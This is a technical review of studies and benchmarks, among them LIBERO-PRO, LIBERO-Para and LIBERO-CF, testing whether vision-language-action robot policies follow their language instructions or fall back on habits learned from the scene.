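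Another weakness of rewording tests is that a policy will keep its score whether it understands every paraphrase or ignores language. LIBERO's Goal suite is an exception because the scene doesn't reveal the task, so a high score after rewording does show that the model used the words.

### Nonsense, missing objects and moved objects

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, argue that high scores on the original LIBERO benchmark come from memorizing the training tasks. In one demonstration, they took a familiar task and separately tested moving the target object, removing it, replacing it with an unrelated object, and replacing the instruction with nonsense. The arm followed nearly the same path each time, and when the object was gone, it still went to where the object had been.

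Three of these changes concern vision rather than language. When an arm closes on an empty spot, the model is failing to use the camera image at least as much as the instruction. Zhou and colleagues present the result for nonsense instructions as a picture of overlaid paths, and their score tables cover other changes, so it is hard to tell how often a nonsense instruction makes no difference.

The main experiment ran each task fifty times for each change. The table gives the average success rate across all forty tasks, in percent, calculated from the task-by-task scores on the project's *LIBERO PRO Webpage*.

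| Change | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 92 | 97 |
| Look of the objects | 96 | 90 | 96 |
| Wording of the instruction | 98 | 92 | 96 |
| Positions of the objects | 0 | 0.5 | 21 |
| The task itself | 0 | 0 | 1 |

(The "OpenVLA" here is probably OpenVLA-OFT, because the original OpenVLA scores around 76 percent on the unchanged benchmark.)

Zhou and colleagues write that the models can't follow even slightly rephrased instructions, but in their own tests rewording barely lowered the scores. Elsewhere they attribute this stability to overfitting, which is plausible for the Spatial, Object and Long suites but not for Goal. The three models scored 98, 93 and 97 percent on Goal with reworded instructions, so they must have been using the words.

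The near-zero scores for changed tasks are more damaging. The team changed the target object or the action, as in "pick up the bowl" instead of "pick up the bottle", and made sure every object and action appeared somewhere in training. In the Goal scene, the same models choose correctly among ten trained tasks but almost never complete a changed one, as a task selector would. However, the new tasks may also have added new objects to the scene, so some failures may have causes other than ignoring the instruction.

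Moving the objects lowered success rates nearly as much, even though the instruction stayed the same. π0.5 averaged 38 percent on Goal, succeeding in at least 88 percent of trials on four tasks and in none on the other six. A robot that can't find a moved bowl will fail whether or not it understands the word "bowl", so these scores are weak evidence of how well a model understands language.

Later measurements cast some doubt on the rewording result. In *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment*, Dalal, Patel and colleagues (2026) report that OpenVLA-OFT scores 74.4 percent on LIBERO-PRO's rewording test, and that the nine methods they compare score between 53.6 and 97.0 percent.

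### Blank instructions

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how ten models handled changes to seven things, including the camera angle, the lighting and the wording of the instruction. Rewriting the instructions in richer, more complex language lowered scores by 25.3 points on average, the second-smallest drop of the seven. The researchers call this a minor effect and conclude that models "tend to ignore language instructions completely".

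The average loss of 25 points from rewording the instruction is minor only by comparison with the loss of about 62 points from changes to the camera. The effect of rewording also varied widely between models. OpenVLA-OFT fell from 97.1 to 81.5 percent, π0 from 94.2 to 61.0, and the original OpenVLA from 76.5 to 26.8. The original OpenVLA lost about two thirds of its successes when the instruction was reworded, so it was not ignoring the instruction.

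Rewording the instructions reduced OpenVLA-OFT's performance relatively little, so the team's question about that model is still worth asking. They consider three explanations: the model may understand language well enough to cope with rewording, it may pick out a few keywords, or it may hardly use the instruction at all. They doubt the keyword explanation because the model did almost as well on rewrites that replaced the keywords with common-sense descriptions.

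Three tests were used to decide between the explanations. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on the Object suite barely changed when the instruction was left empty. When all the camera images were blacked out, success fell to nearly zero across the models tested. The third test changed the goal within a scene, for example from "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce". Success dropped to almost nothing, particularly for OpenVLA-OFT, and the arm tended to go for the original object.

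These experiments are strong evidence that OpenVLA-OFT neglects the instruction in scenes with one familiar task. If the model relied on the scene only when the instruction was blank, it should have reached for the tomato sauce when asked. But this conclusion doesn't extend to the whole benchmark. Fei and colleagues report that blank instructions caused a significant drop in performance only on the Long suite, which is hard to reconcile with the Goal suite, where the instruction is essential.

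They think long tasks depend more on the instruction. That seems doubtful, because a model that Lian and colleagues trained without instructions completed 86 percent of Long trials. The empty input may instead have slightly disturbed OpenVLA-OFT's movements, causing errors that accumulated over a longer task.

### What a synonym costs

In *LIBERO-Para*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that rewording instructions seriously hurts performance. They wrote 4,092 paraphrases of the ten Goal instructions and left the scene unchanged. Some paraphrases change the wording of the action, as in "fire up the stove" or "could you turn on the stove?", and others change the name of the object, as in "turn on the cooktop". According to *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), 870 paraphrases vary only the action, 259 only the object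 and 2,963 both.

Success rates fell by 22.8 to 51.9 percentage points. The table gives the rates in percent, with separate averages for paraphrases that keep the object's original name (sometimes with an extra word, as in "gas stove") and those that replace it.

| Model | Original instruction | All paraphrases | Object name kept | Object name replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.8 | 76.0 | 89.4 | 63.8 |
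| π0.5 | 97.6 | 71.4 | 88.5 | 56.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on Goal | 97.9 | 64.7 | 90.0 | 41.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all four suites | 96.1 | 63.7 | 90.4 | 39.4 |
| X-VLA | 97.8 | 62.1 | 80.2 | 46.1 |
| VLA-Adapter | 98.2 | 46.3 | 66.2 | 29.1 |
| π0.5 with a frozen backbone | 78.6 | 39.1 | 50.0 | 30.2 |

Replacing the noun causes most of the drop. When the noun is kept, the first four models in the table lose less than ten points, even though many of those paraphrases restructure the whole sentence. Kim and colleagues suggest that an object such as a stove allows few actions, so the model can recover from an unfamiliar verb but not from an unfamiliar noun. The demonstrations also nearly always use the same name for each object.

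Catastrophic forgetting doesn't seem to explain these failures, because freezing the pretrained backbone during fine-tuning didn't help. The frozen version of π0.5 did worse on the original instructions and lost a similar share of its successes when the noun changed. The backbone surely learned what a cooktop is in pretraining and may still encode "cooktop" and "stove" as related words, while the action expert, which trained only on "stove", fails to treat the two encodings alike. Training on four times as many tasks didn't help either, based on a comparison of two versions of OpenVLA-OFT.

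Some of the paraphrases are unfair tests. They include hints such as "The stove is still off" and questions such as "Is the stove heating up?", and the success rate was only around 48 percent for each type. A person might reasonably answer the question instead of turning on the stove. The results for plain synonyms don't depend on these cases.

The team also checked whether the arm was attempting the right task when it failed. For each task, they averaged the successful paths and measured how far each failed path was from that average. If a failed path was further from the average than any successful path, they counted it as a failure to identify the task. By this measure, in between 79.5 and 95.5 percent of failures the arm had not identified the task, rather than failing at the right one. The measure doesn't show whether the arm was doing another trained task or just wandering.

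### How much of a score needs the instruction

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, largely resolve the contradiction. They point out that a blank prompt can't show whether a model ignores language or just falls back on the scene when the text is useless. They therefore used the instruction for another task in the same suite. The scene and the test for success stayed the same, so the robot could succeed only by doing the scene's usual task despite the instruction. From this they calculated a language share,

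language share = (s_correct − s_wrong) / s_correct

where s_correct is the success rate with the right instruction and s_wrong the rate with the wrong one. A share of 0 means that the model did just as well with the wrong instruction, and a share of 1 means that it never succeeded with it. The share is an upper limit on how much the model needs the instruction, because a fluent wrong sentence can also lead it astray.

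The tests covered the original OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5. The last two columns show the results for a paraphrase of the instruction that kept the object names.

| Model | Language share, Object | Language share, Goal | Change in success from a paraphrase, Goal | Share of instruction-dependent success lost, Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 2% | 100% | −10.4 points | 10% |
| π0.5 | 67% | 100% | −7.2 points | 7% |
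| Original OpenVLA | at least 97% | 100% | −36.8 points | 48% |

On the Object suite, OpenVLA-OFT fetched the usual item in 96 percent of trials when the instruction named another one. On the Goal suite, it never did the original task when given the wrong instruction. Whether this family of models ignores language therefore depends on the suite.

A paraphrase that is no more misleading than another task's instruction can lower the success rate by at most s_correct − s_wrong, which is about two points for OpenVLA-OFT on Object. Consistent with this limit, paraphrasing measurably lowered the success rates of OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 only on Goal, while the original OpenVLA, which depended on the instruction in every suite, lost between 15.6 and 38.0 points.

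LIBERO-Para uses only the Goal suite, where ignoring the instruction hurts a model's performance most. It also replaces object names, which Li and colleagues avoided. On paraphrases that keep the names, the two studies found similar drops. OpenVLA-OFT lost 7.9 points in LIBERO-Para and 10.4 in Li and colleagues' study, while π0.5 lost 9.1 and 7.2. The drops in LIBERO-Plus look smaller partly because it averages over all four suites.

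A model with a high language share can still understand language poorly. The original OpenVLA had the highest shares but performed worst on paraphrased instructions. On Spatial, its success rate fell by 14.8 points with synonyms, 48.0 with restructured sentences, and 28.8 with typos and odd capitals. It seems to rely heavily on the exact wording used in training. On the Object suite, giving π0.5 the wrong instruction cut its successes by two thirds, but paraphrasing caused no measurable drop. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that π0.5 acts mostly as a task selector on tasks from that suite.

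A language model wrote the paraphrases and another classified them as equivalent to the originals, but one of the researchers checked them by hand and found that 78 of the 240 changed the task. When the team removed these, the estimated performance losses stayed within their original error margins.

### Why voting does not help

If one paraphrase confuses the robot, an engineer might give it several and take a vote. Language models often do better when software samples several answers and keeps the most common one. Li and colleagues tried the equivalent for robots. They ran the policy once for each wording and carried out the action closest to all the others. (An average could be dangerous, since the average of a grasp from the left and one from the right is a collision.)

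The averaging case shows why this may fail. Suppose a* is the correct action and the policy's action for wording k is A_k = a* + b_k + ε_k, where b_k is the systematic error that this wording causes and ε_k is random noise with mean zero. For the average Ā of K actions,

E‖Ā − a*‖² = ‖(1/K) Σ b_k‖² + (1/K²) Σ E‖ε_k‖²

The noise term shrinks as K grows, but the error from the wordings shrinks only if the different b_k cancel out. The experiments suggest that they mostly don't, and that the paraphrases push the policy off course in a shared direction, which a vote can't correct. On the Spatial suite, the original OpenVLA succeeded in 85.6 percent of trials with the training sentence and 47.6 percent with a single paraphrase. A vote among three paraphrases gave 53.2 percent, and always using the paraphrase about which the policy was most confident gave 57.6 percent.

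Training on paraphrases did work. The team trained the original OpenVLA for about another hour on the same demonstrations with varied wording. Its success rate rose to 83.6 percent on a first set of paraphrases and was the same on wordings the team had withheld from training. A control model with the same extra training but no new wording reached only 50.8 percent on the first set.

The retrained model was still using the instruction. When given another task's instruction, it did the scene's usual task in only 2.8 percent of trials. This check was needed to interpret the improved score, because a model that ignored the instruction would also be unaffected by paraphrases.

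### Two language tests, two rankings

In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) ran six newer systems on both language tests, three times each. Two of them, FastWAM and Cosmos Policy, are world action models like DreamZero. The table gives success rates in percent.

| System | Goal suite, original wording | LIBERO-Plus, language changes | LIBERO-Para |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnifoLM-VLA-0 | 97.7 | 91.1 | 82.2 |
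| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 97.9 | 89.0 | 75.7 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 99.3 | 83.9 | 74.3 |
| π0.5 | 97.9 | 86.0 | 71.3 |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.9 | 89.1 | 70.5 |
| FastWAM | 96.5 | 67.0 | 51.2 |

The best and worst systems differ by less than three points on the original wording but by 31 points on LIBERO-Para. FastWAM learns to predict video, yet it loses nearly half its successes when instructions are paraphrased, so learning to predict video doesn't by itself make a robot better at handling new wording. Wang and colleagues regard only the results for GR00T N1.7, π0.5 and FastWAM as strictly comparable, but those three still span 23 points.

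The two tests rank the systems differently. Cosmos Policy comes second on LIBERO-Plus and fifth on LIBERO-Para, while GR00T N1.7 moves from fifth to third. The researchers attribute this to how each benchmark rewords instructions. The suites probably matter too, since a system that relies heavily on the scene can do well on the three LIBERO-Plus suites other than Goal. A claim that a VLA is "robust to language" means little unless it specifies the suite and the kind of rewording.

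### Small talk around the command

People also add irrelevant remarks to their requests. In *Bring the Apple, Not the Sofa*, Moskalenko, Pugacheva and colleagues (2026) put irrelevant text before or after the command and left the command itself unchanged. They also paid people to rephrase the commands. These are the success rates, in percent, for two of their models.

| Instruction | OpenVLA, Goal | OpenVLA, Object | π0, Goal | π0, Object |
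|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.5 | 87.3 | 91.5 | 97.5 |
| With one extra word, such as "moreover" | 67.6 | 86.3 | 91.6 | 97.4 |
| With 3–5 unrelated words | 43.5 | 74.2 | 77.9 | 94.8 |
| With 7–10 unrelated words | 18.9 | 56.2 | 44.8 | 84.9 |
| With the location of another object | 25.5 | 72.5 | 55.6 | 85.9 |
| Rephrased by a person | 58.2 | 80.0 | 78.5 | 89.7 |

The effect again differed between suites, with the longest remarks lowering π0's score by nearly 47 points on Goal but less than 13 on Object. A policy that ignored language would have lost nothing in either suite.

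Adding remarks about objects in the scene to an instruction hurts performance more than adding unrelated remarks of similar length. Moskalenko and colleagues suggest that words resembling a command draw the network's attention away from the real one. In the Habitat 2.0 household simulator, they told a robot controlled by the LLARP model to find a lid and move it to a black table. When they added "On the sofa there's an apple", the robot went to the sofa to look for the lid, didn't find it, and wandered around picking up other things. Remarks of this kind reduced LLARP's success rate from 98.3 to 46.2 percent.

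The words influenced the robot here, but it still pursued the wrong goal. Likewise, when a long remark accompanied "turn on the stove", π0 picked up a cup. Without such remarks, OpenVLA and π0 usually reached for the right object, and their failures tended to come later, while they were moving it. The extra text seems to change what the robot attempts more than how well it moves. For a separable goal, this matters as much as neglect, because an operator can't reliably set a goal if a passing comment can replace it.

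### Impossible requests

If someone asks for the ketchup and there is none, a useful robot would stop or say so. In LIBERO-PRO's removed-object test, a model instead reaches the arm toward the empty spot.

Li and colleagues tested impossible instructions more systematically, though this wasn't their main purpose. On the Long suite, none of the substituted instructions could be carried out in the scene. π0.5 still completed the scene's usual task about 61 percent as often as it did with the correct instruction, which gives it a language share of 39 percent. The original OpenVLA almost never completed the usual task, but this doesn't show that it recognized the instruction as impossible, since it may have just moved the arm aimlessly.

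Ordinary imitation learning doesn't teach a robot to decline impossible requests, because demonstrators record tasks that can be done and the network is trained to produce a movement at every step. To teach this, developers would have to add impossible requests to the training data, with stopping or refusing as the correct response.

A test of whether a model rejects impossible requests should also include feasible ones, because otherwise a robot that refuses everything would pass. The feasible requests should include instructions the model hasn't seen in that scene, because it could learn to refuse all of those. It would then correctly refuse a request for missing ketchup, but also refuse to pick up a bowl right in front of it.

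## Simulation tests that give a different valid instruction in a familiar scene

Asking for a different object on the table is a clearer test than asking for ketchup that isn't there. Suppose every demonstration in a scene put the alphabet soup in a basket, and someone now asks for the tomato sauce next to the soup. Because the scene is familiar and the request is feasible, an experimenter can tell whether the robot follows or neglects the instruction by watching whether it reaches for the sauce or the soup.

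A substituted instruction is an ordinary sentence that calls for a different result, unlike a blank instruction or a paraphrase. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026), which presents a benchmark for two-armed robots, uses the term "counterfactual minimal pair" for two episodes that have the same camera pixels, joint positions and object positions but instructions that differ in one respect. Any systematic difference in behaviour must therefore come from the instruction.

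Li and colleagues had already given the robot another task's instruction in a familiar scene, but their language share measure counts only how often the robot did the usual task. Scoring the instructed task as well shows how often the robot did neither task, which can mean that it reached for the right object but mishandled it.

### LIBERO-CF

Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF, a benchmark of this kind, from LIBERO's existing scenes. It has 50 tasks in four suites. The instructions in CF-Spatial (15 tasks) target objects that were only background in the original tasks, and those in CF-Object (10) target a different item from the usual one. CF-Long (10) has multi-step instructions with new targets, and CF-OOD (15) has instructions naming objects that never appeared in the fine-tuning data.

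The team ran each task 50 times, using the official LIBERO versions of OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5 and a version of X-VLA that they fine-tuned. They recorded the grounding rate, which is the share of trials in which the gripper touches the object named in the instruction, and the success rate. They also scored the same trials against the scene's original task. The table shows averages over the four suites, in percent.

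| Model | Touches the instructed object | Touches the trained object | Completes the instructed task | Completes the trained task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 83.6 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 28.8 | 63.0 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 | 65.6 | 13.2 | 60.9 |
| X-VLA | 37.3 | 56.1 | 13.8 | 39.3 |

π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT complete well over 90 percent of LIBERO's ordinary tasks. With a different instruction in the same scenes, π0.5 completed the uninstructed task more than four times as often as the instructed one, and OpenVLA-OFT almost never followed the new instruction.

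The averages hide large differences between suites. The next table gives the grounding rate for the instructed object, followed by the rate for the trained object.

| Model | CF-Spatial | CF-Object | CF-Long | CF-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6.8 / 84.7 | 2.0 / 99.6 | 4.0 / 62.9 | 6.0 / 87.3 |
| π0 | 70.9 / 37.1 | 6.0 / 59.4 | 20.4 / 83.1 | 18.0 / 72.4 |
| π0.5 | 39.3 / 61.3 | 11.4 / 68.8 | 51.6 / 58.4 | 20.7 / 74.0 |

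On CF-Spatial, π0 touched the instructed object about twice as often as the trained one, and it did much better there than its successor. X-VLA was also an exception on CF-Long, where it completed the instructed task in 47.6 percent of trials and the original task in 9.1 percent. So neglect is common in these models, but its frequency depends on the combination of model and scene.

Some pairs in the table add up to more than 100 because the gripper can touch both objects in one trial. If the arm brushes the tomato sauce on its way to the soup, the trial counts for both objects, so the grounding rate can overstate how often a model follows the instruction.

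Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, repeated the test with newer models and a stricter measure, which counts only a committed approach or an attempt to handle the object. They used LIBERO's Object suite, where each scene has six items, and asked for each of the five items other than the usual target. π0.5 went for the instructed item in 13.0 percent of trials and the usual target in 86.5 percent. GR00T N1.7 and two world action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, went for the instructed item in less than 2 percent of trials. On physical robots in six scenes, π0.5 went for the instructed item in 10.8 percent of trials and GR00T N1.7 in 4.2 percent. These results closely match those from CF-Object, and the world action models' failures show that learning to predict video does not prevent this kind of neglect.

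*Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a milder preference for the usual object. In a CF-Object test, a policy trained on unfiltered data grasped the instructed object in 28.3 percent of trials and the usual one in 40.3 percent.

### The same models without an instruction

Fang and colleagues also ran the ordinary LIBERO tasks with the instruction removed. The table gives success rates in percent.

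| Model | With instructions, average | Without: Spatial | Without: Object | Without: Goal | Without: Long | Without: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 83.2 | 98.2 | 10.0 | 85.0 | 69.1 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 28.0 | 26.8 | 3.4 | 15.6 | 18.5 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 68.2 | 56.6 | 10.2 | 71.6 | 51.7 |

They write that all three models keep high performance, which is fair for OpenVLA-OFT but hardly for π0, which lost four fifths of its successes. Two of the tasks in Long share a scene, so the best possible score using images alone is 75 percent instead of 77.5, and OpenVLA-OFT is not far below 75.

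Without instructions, π0.5 scored almost three times as high as π0, but with counterfactual instructions, the two touched the instructed object about equally often. A model's score without instructions therefore appears to be a poor predictor of how it will respond to a different instruction. π0 seems to need an instruction to work properly, yet naming another object in the instruction often fails to redirect it.

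On their project page, Fang and colleagues also report that success falls to near zero when a model gets the instruction but no images. They take this as a sign of strong reliance on vision, but even a robot that understood the request perfectly would fail to pick up a bowl it could not see.

The low scores on Goal can come from completing the wrong task as well as from failing to complete any. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, checked after every step whether the robot had completed any of the ten tasks that share the Goal scene. With an empty instruction, π0.5 completed one of them in 94.0 percent of 200 episodes, usually by putting the bowl on the plate, but it completed the task the benchmark was scoring in only 9.0 percent.

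Two other models that Jang and colleagues tested, FastWAM and Evo-1, also chose the bowl and plate most often. NVIDIA's own Goal version of GR00T N1.7 most often put the bowl on top of the cabinet. π0.5, FastWAM and Evo-1 may have favored the plate because they apparently trained on all four LIBERO suites together, and every task in the Spatial suite puts a bowl on a plate. Whatever the reason, the vision-only prior over the scene's ten demonstrated tasks was far from even.

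### Taking the familiar object away

Fang and colleagues mapped where π0.5 grasped in 50 trials on tasks from CF-Spatial to see how the instruction and the scene interact. With the original instruction, the grasps clustered tightly around the trained object. With no instruction, they still centred mainly on that object. With a counterfactual instruction, they spread around both the trained object and the one in the instruction.

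The team then removed the trained object from the CF-Spatial scenes and kept the counterfactual instructions the same.

| Model | Grounding, trained object present | Grounding, trained object removed | Success, trained object present | Success, trained object removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6.8% | 31.9% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| π0 | 70.9% | 92.7% | 34.4% | 51.1% |
| π0.5 | 39.3% | 68.5% | 24.4% | 54.4% |
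| Average | 39.0% | 64.4% | 20.0% | 40.0% |

Fang and colleagues conclude that the trained object acts as a visual attractor, drawing the arm towards its usual behaviour despite the instruction. This seems right, but the rise in the grounding rate does not by itself show that the instruction has any influence, because a robot that ignores the instruction will also go to the right object more often when there are fewer objects on the table.

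Suppose, for example, that from the images alone a model has a 90 percent chance of reaching for the trained object and a 5 percent chance of reaching for each of two others. The instruction multiplies the probability of the object it names by a factor r, and the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 100 percent. Assume also that removing the trained object doesn't change the ratio between the probabilities of the other two.

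| Influence of the instruction | Chance of reaching for the named object | The same with the trained object removed |
|---|---|---|
| None (r = 1) | 5% | 50% |
| Moderate (r = 4) | 17% | 80% |

The chance rises steeply in both rows, so the level after removal is more informative than the rise. π0's 92.7 percent is unlikely to be luck unless almost nothing else was left within reach. OpenVLA-OFT's 31.9 percent could easily come from a policy that ignores the words and picks up whatever remains. As in the second row, the instruction most likely does influence what π0 and π0.5 choose, but often too weakly to overcome a strong preference for the trained object.

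In LIBERO-PRO, a model whose target had disappeared still reached for the empty spot. In CF-Spatial, removing the familiar object led to a large improvement, which suggests that seeing the object matters as well as its location. If only location mattered, removing the object would have changed little.

Success doubled without further training, so the robots already had the skill for many of the tasks they had been failing. The ratio of tasks completed to correct objects touched also rose. For π0.5, it was about 62 percent with the trained object present and about 79 percent without it. The trained object may keep interfering after the gripper has reached the right one, or some of the correct contacts made while it was present may have been accidental.

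### LangGap

Hou and Zhao asked which parts of an instruction a model neglects. Their benchmark, LangGap, adds 59 tasks to LIBERO's usual 40, again without changing the starting scenes. The new tasks vary the meaning of the instruction in four ways. They checked in the simulator that each task was physically possible and ran π0.5 for 20 episodes per task.

| Change | Example | New tasks | π0.5's success rate |
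|---|---|---|---|
| Object to move | The ramekin instead of the bowl | 38 | 29.3% |
| Target location | Onto the stove instead of the plate | 13 | 0% |
| Spatial description | The bowl beside the plate instead of the one beside the ramekin | 5 | 11.0% |
| Action | Open the drawer instead of moving the bowl | 3 | 31.7% |
| All new tasks | | 59 | 21.4% |
| Original tasks | | 40 | 93.8% |

π0.5 failed in all 260 episodes with a changed target location. Hou and Zhao conclude that the model almost completely ignores words for target locations but partly understands words for objects. They call for dedicated mechanisms to handle spatial relations.

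Their breakdown by suite casts doubt on this. Twelve of the 13 changed-target tasks come from the Spatial suite, where changing the object was nearly as harmful, with 3 successes in 160 episodes. Almost all the successes with changed objects came from the Goal and Object suites. Goal has the only changed-target task outside Spatial, and π0.5 failed it 20 times out of 20 while succeeding in 33.8 percent of the episodes with changed objects in that suite. The contrast is real, but one task is weak evidence for a general claim about location words. Most of the gap between 29.3 percent and zero may come from differences between the suites.

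It is also unclear why π0.5 succeeded in 37.7 percent of LangGap's changed-object episodes in the Object suite, but only 5.8 percent of CF-Object trials and 11.5 percent in Jiang and colleagues' version. The choice of substitute objects may explain the difference. Success on individual changed-object tasks ranged from 0 to 80 percent, and Hou and Zhao think the model succeeds when a new instruction happens to match a pattern from training. Zhang and colleagues found that π0.5 often goes to where the requested object stood in its own training scene. If the object is in the same place in the new scene, the robot will pick it up without having looked for it.

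The other models did worse on the new tasks, with success rates of 8.6 percent for π0, 6.4 percent for SmolVLA and 2.7 percent for π0-FAST. But in Hou and Zhao's set-up, these models also completed fewer than half of the original tasks. π0 completed 48.3 percent, compared with 94.2 percent for Fang and colleagues' version. Poor physical execution therefore probably explains much of the models' low scores on new instructions.

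### Extra demonstrations

Hou and Zhao then tried to close the gap with more data. They programmed a controller to demonstrate some of the new tasks, fine-tuned π0.5 on different data mixtures, and tested it on new tasks included in its training.

| Training tasks | Demonstrations | New tasks tested | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 new | 56 | 1 | 3.75% | 90% |
| 5 new, 1 original | 300 | 5 | 0% | 28% |
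| 5 new, 40 original | about 2,000 | the same 5 | 0% | 4% |
| 16 new | about 2,400 | 16 | 26.2% | 6.2% |
| 16 new, 40 original | 4,093 | the same 16 | 26.2% | 27.5% |

A single new task was easy to learn, but Hou and Zhao rightly attribute this to memorization. The benefit disappeared as the number of tasks grew. The difference between 26.2 and 27.5 percent is about one episode in 80. On all 59 new tasks, including those left out of training, the two models trained on the largest mixtures scored 22.8 and 20.4 percent, compared with 21.4 percent for the original π0.5.

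These results probably reflect a problem in the training rather than the fundamental limitation of current VLAs that Hou and Zhao see in them. The scores are for tasks the model had just practised, and the model trained on 16 new tasks did worse on them than before it had seen any demonstrations. The original π0.5 scored 97 percent on Goal in the same study, so it can learn to carry out ten instructions in one scene. In *RoboFollow*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) also taught π0.5 sixteen tasks in a single simulated scene, with 50 demonstrations each, and the model chose the right behaviour almost every time. Hou and Zhao fine-tuned only a small set of added weights on one consumer graphics card, with eight examples per training step, and their experiment shows only that this method failed.

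### Failing to heed and failing to execute

Low success on a new instruction may have nothing to do with language. The robot may, for example, reach for the correct object, such as a ramekin, but fail to grip it. LangGap can't distinguish this from instruction neglect because it records only whether the robot completed the task. LIBERO-CF can, at least partly, because it also records whether the robot touched the instructed object. In CF-Spatial, π0 touched that object in 70.9 percent of trials but completed only 34.4 percent of the tasks, so many of its failures came after it had found the right object.

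The scores for the original task are better evidence of neglect than the low success rates. A robot that smoothly puts the soup in the basket when asked for tomato sauce did not fail because it mishandled the sauce. In CF-Object, π0.5 did the original task instead of the requested one in 66.8 percent of trials. Lack of skill is an even less likely explanation in Jiang and colleagues' version, because every object they asked for had its own demonstrations elsewhere in the training set, and the movement and destination stayed the same.

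In the physical trials with the tape, mustard and Pringles, the arm sometimes went for the wrong object and sometimes failed to pick up the right one. When asked for the mustard, it went for the mustard six times and picked it up three times. It also took the tape three times and tried for the Pringles once. When asked for the Pringles, it went for the right object in eight of ten trials but succeeded in only two. Most of the Pringles failures were problems with the grasp, so the lower success count doesn't mean the arm neglected that instruction more often.

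The arm's wrong choices are not always the object it was trained to pick up. In another scene, Fang and colleagues demonstrated only picking up a cup, then asked for a Rubik's Cube or a basketball. When asked for the cube, the arm made four wrong choices, the cup once and the basketball three times. The researchers count all four as counterfactual failures, but a habit of picking up the cup cannot explain the three choices of the basketball, which the fine-tuning data had never included.

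In at least 34 percent of CF-Object trials, π0 touched neither the instructed object nor the trained one. Zhang and colleagues found that π0 goes to where the requested object used to be, so in many of these trials the model may have responded to the object's name but moved the arm to the wrong place. This failure is different from both neglecting the instruction and handling objects clumsily.

*From Intention to Execution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from the one behind LIBERO-CF, studied execution failures more directly. Its test suite, INT-ACT, has 50 tasks in the SimplerEnv simulator with unfamiliar objects, harder wording and distracting objects. The tests score three stages: whether the gripper came close to the correct object at any point (called "correct intention"), whether it grasped the object, and whether the robot completed the task. The scores are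 average rates in percent.

| Model | Correct intention | Grasp | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, robot training on BridgeV2 only | 89.5 | 66.7 | 48.9 |
| π0, pretrained, then fine-tuned on BridgeV2 | 84.5 | 54.4 | 30.4 |
| Magma | 85.4 | 46.5 | 21.6 |
| SpatialVLA | 69.6 | 41.3 | 21.5 |
| Octo, larger version | 41.5 | 14.1 | 2.4 |

The fine-tuned π0 approached the right object in most trials but completed fewer than a third of the tasks. Fang, Zhang and colleagues call this an intention-action gap and argue that the backbone is good at determining what the robot should do, but the robot has difficulty doing it.

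INT-ACT's high intention rates are compatible with LIBERO-CF's seemingly opposite result because the two benchmarks test different uses of the instruction. The original SimplerEnv scenes contain only the object to move and the place to put it, so a robot can approach the right object without using the instruction. The high rates therefore show that robots can recognize a plausible target, but they are much weaker evidence that robots would choose another one on request.

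The rates fall when the scene and the wording are both difficult. The fine-tuned π0 approached the right object in 82.9 percent of trials with distractors and 89.5 percent when it had to work out the object from a common-sense description, but only 38.9 percent when the two were combined. In one combined task, the instruction referred to a carrot as a rabbit's favourite vegetable while a toy bunny stood on the table, and the robot moved wrong objects much more often. Asking for orange juice with an orange nearby confused all the models. The wording probably contributed to these mistakes, since "rabbit" and "orange" fit the distractors, so choosing a wrong object does not always mean that the robot neglected the instruction.

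### How much narrow training explains

The tests in LIBERO-CF, LangGap and Jiang et al. all use models fine-tuned mainly on scenes with one task each. In those scenes, a model can learn to imitate the demonstrations without using the instruction, so the results may be due to the fine-tuning and may not apply to VLAs in general.

Results from the Goal suite support this objection. Jang and colleagues gave two versions of GR00T N1.7 the instruction for another of the ten tasks in the Goal scene. The models completed that task in 92.0 and 96.0 percent of episodes and almost never did the task for which LIBERO had created the starting state. According to Jang and colleagues, *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* reports 97 percent for OpenVLA-OFT in the same kind of test. This type of model touched the trained object in 99.6 percent of CF-Object trials, so the architecture can use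 instructions when its demonstrations require it.

However, the Goal scene came with demonstrations of all ten tasks, so these swaps involve no new instruction–scene pairings, and a model that only used the instruction to choose among trained tasks would pass. *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) tests new pairings in that scene by asking a fine-tuned π0.5 for combinations that nobody demonstrated, such as putting the wine bottle on the stove. When the robot failed but still completed one of the ten original tasks, that task usually shared the object or the destination with the request, so the instruction was still influencing which task the robot performed.

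Guo and colleagues provide the fullest evidence on this point, because they designed RoboFollow so that the training scenes would not give the task away. They measure this with scene entropy, the average uncertainty about the task given the starting scene,

H(T | S) = −Σₛ p(s) Σₜ p(t | s) log₂ p(t | s)

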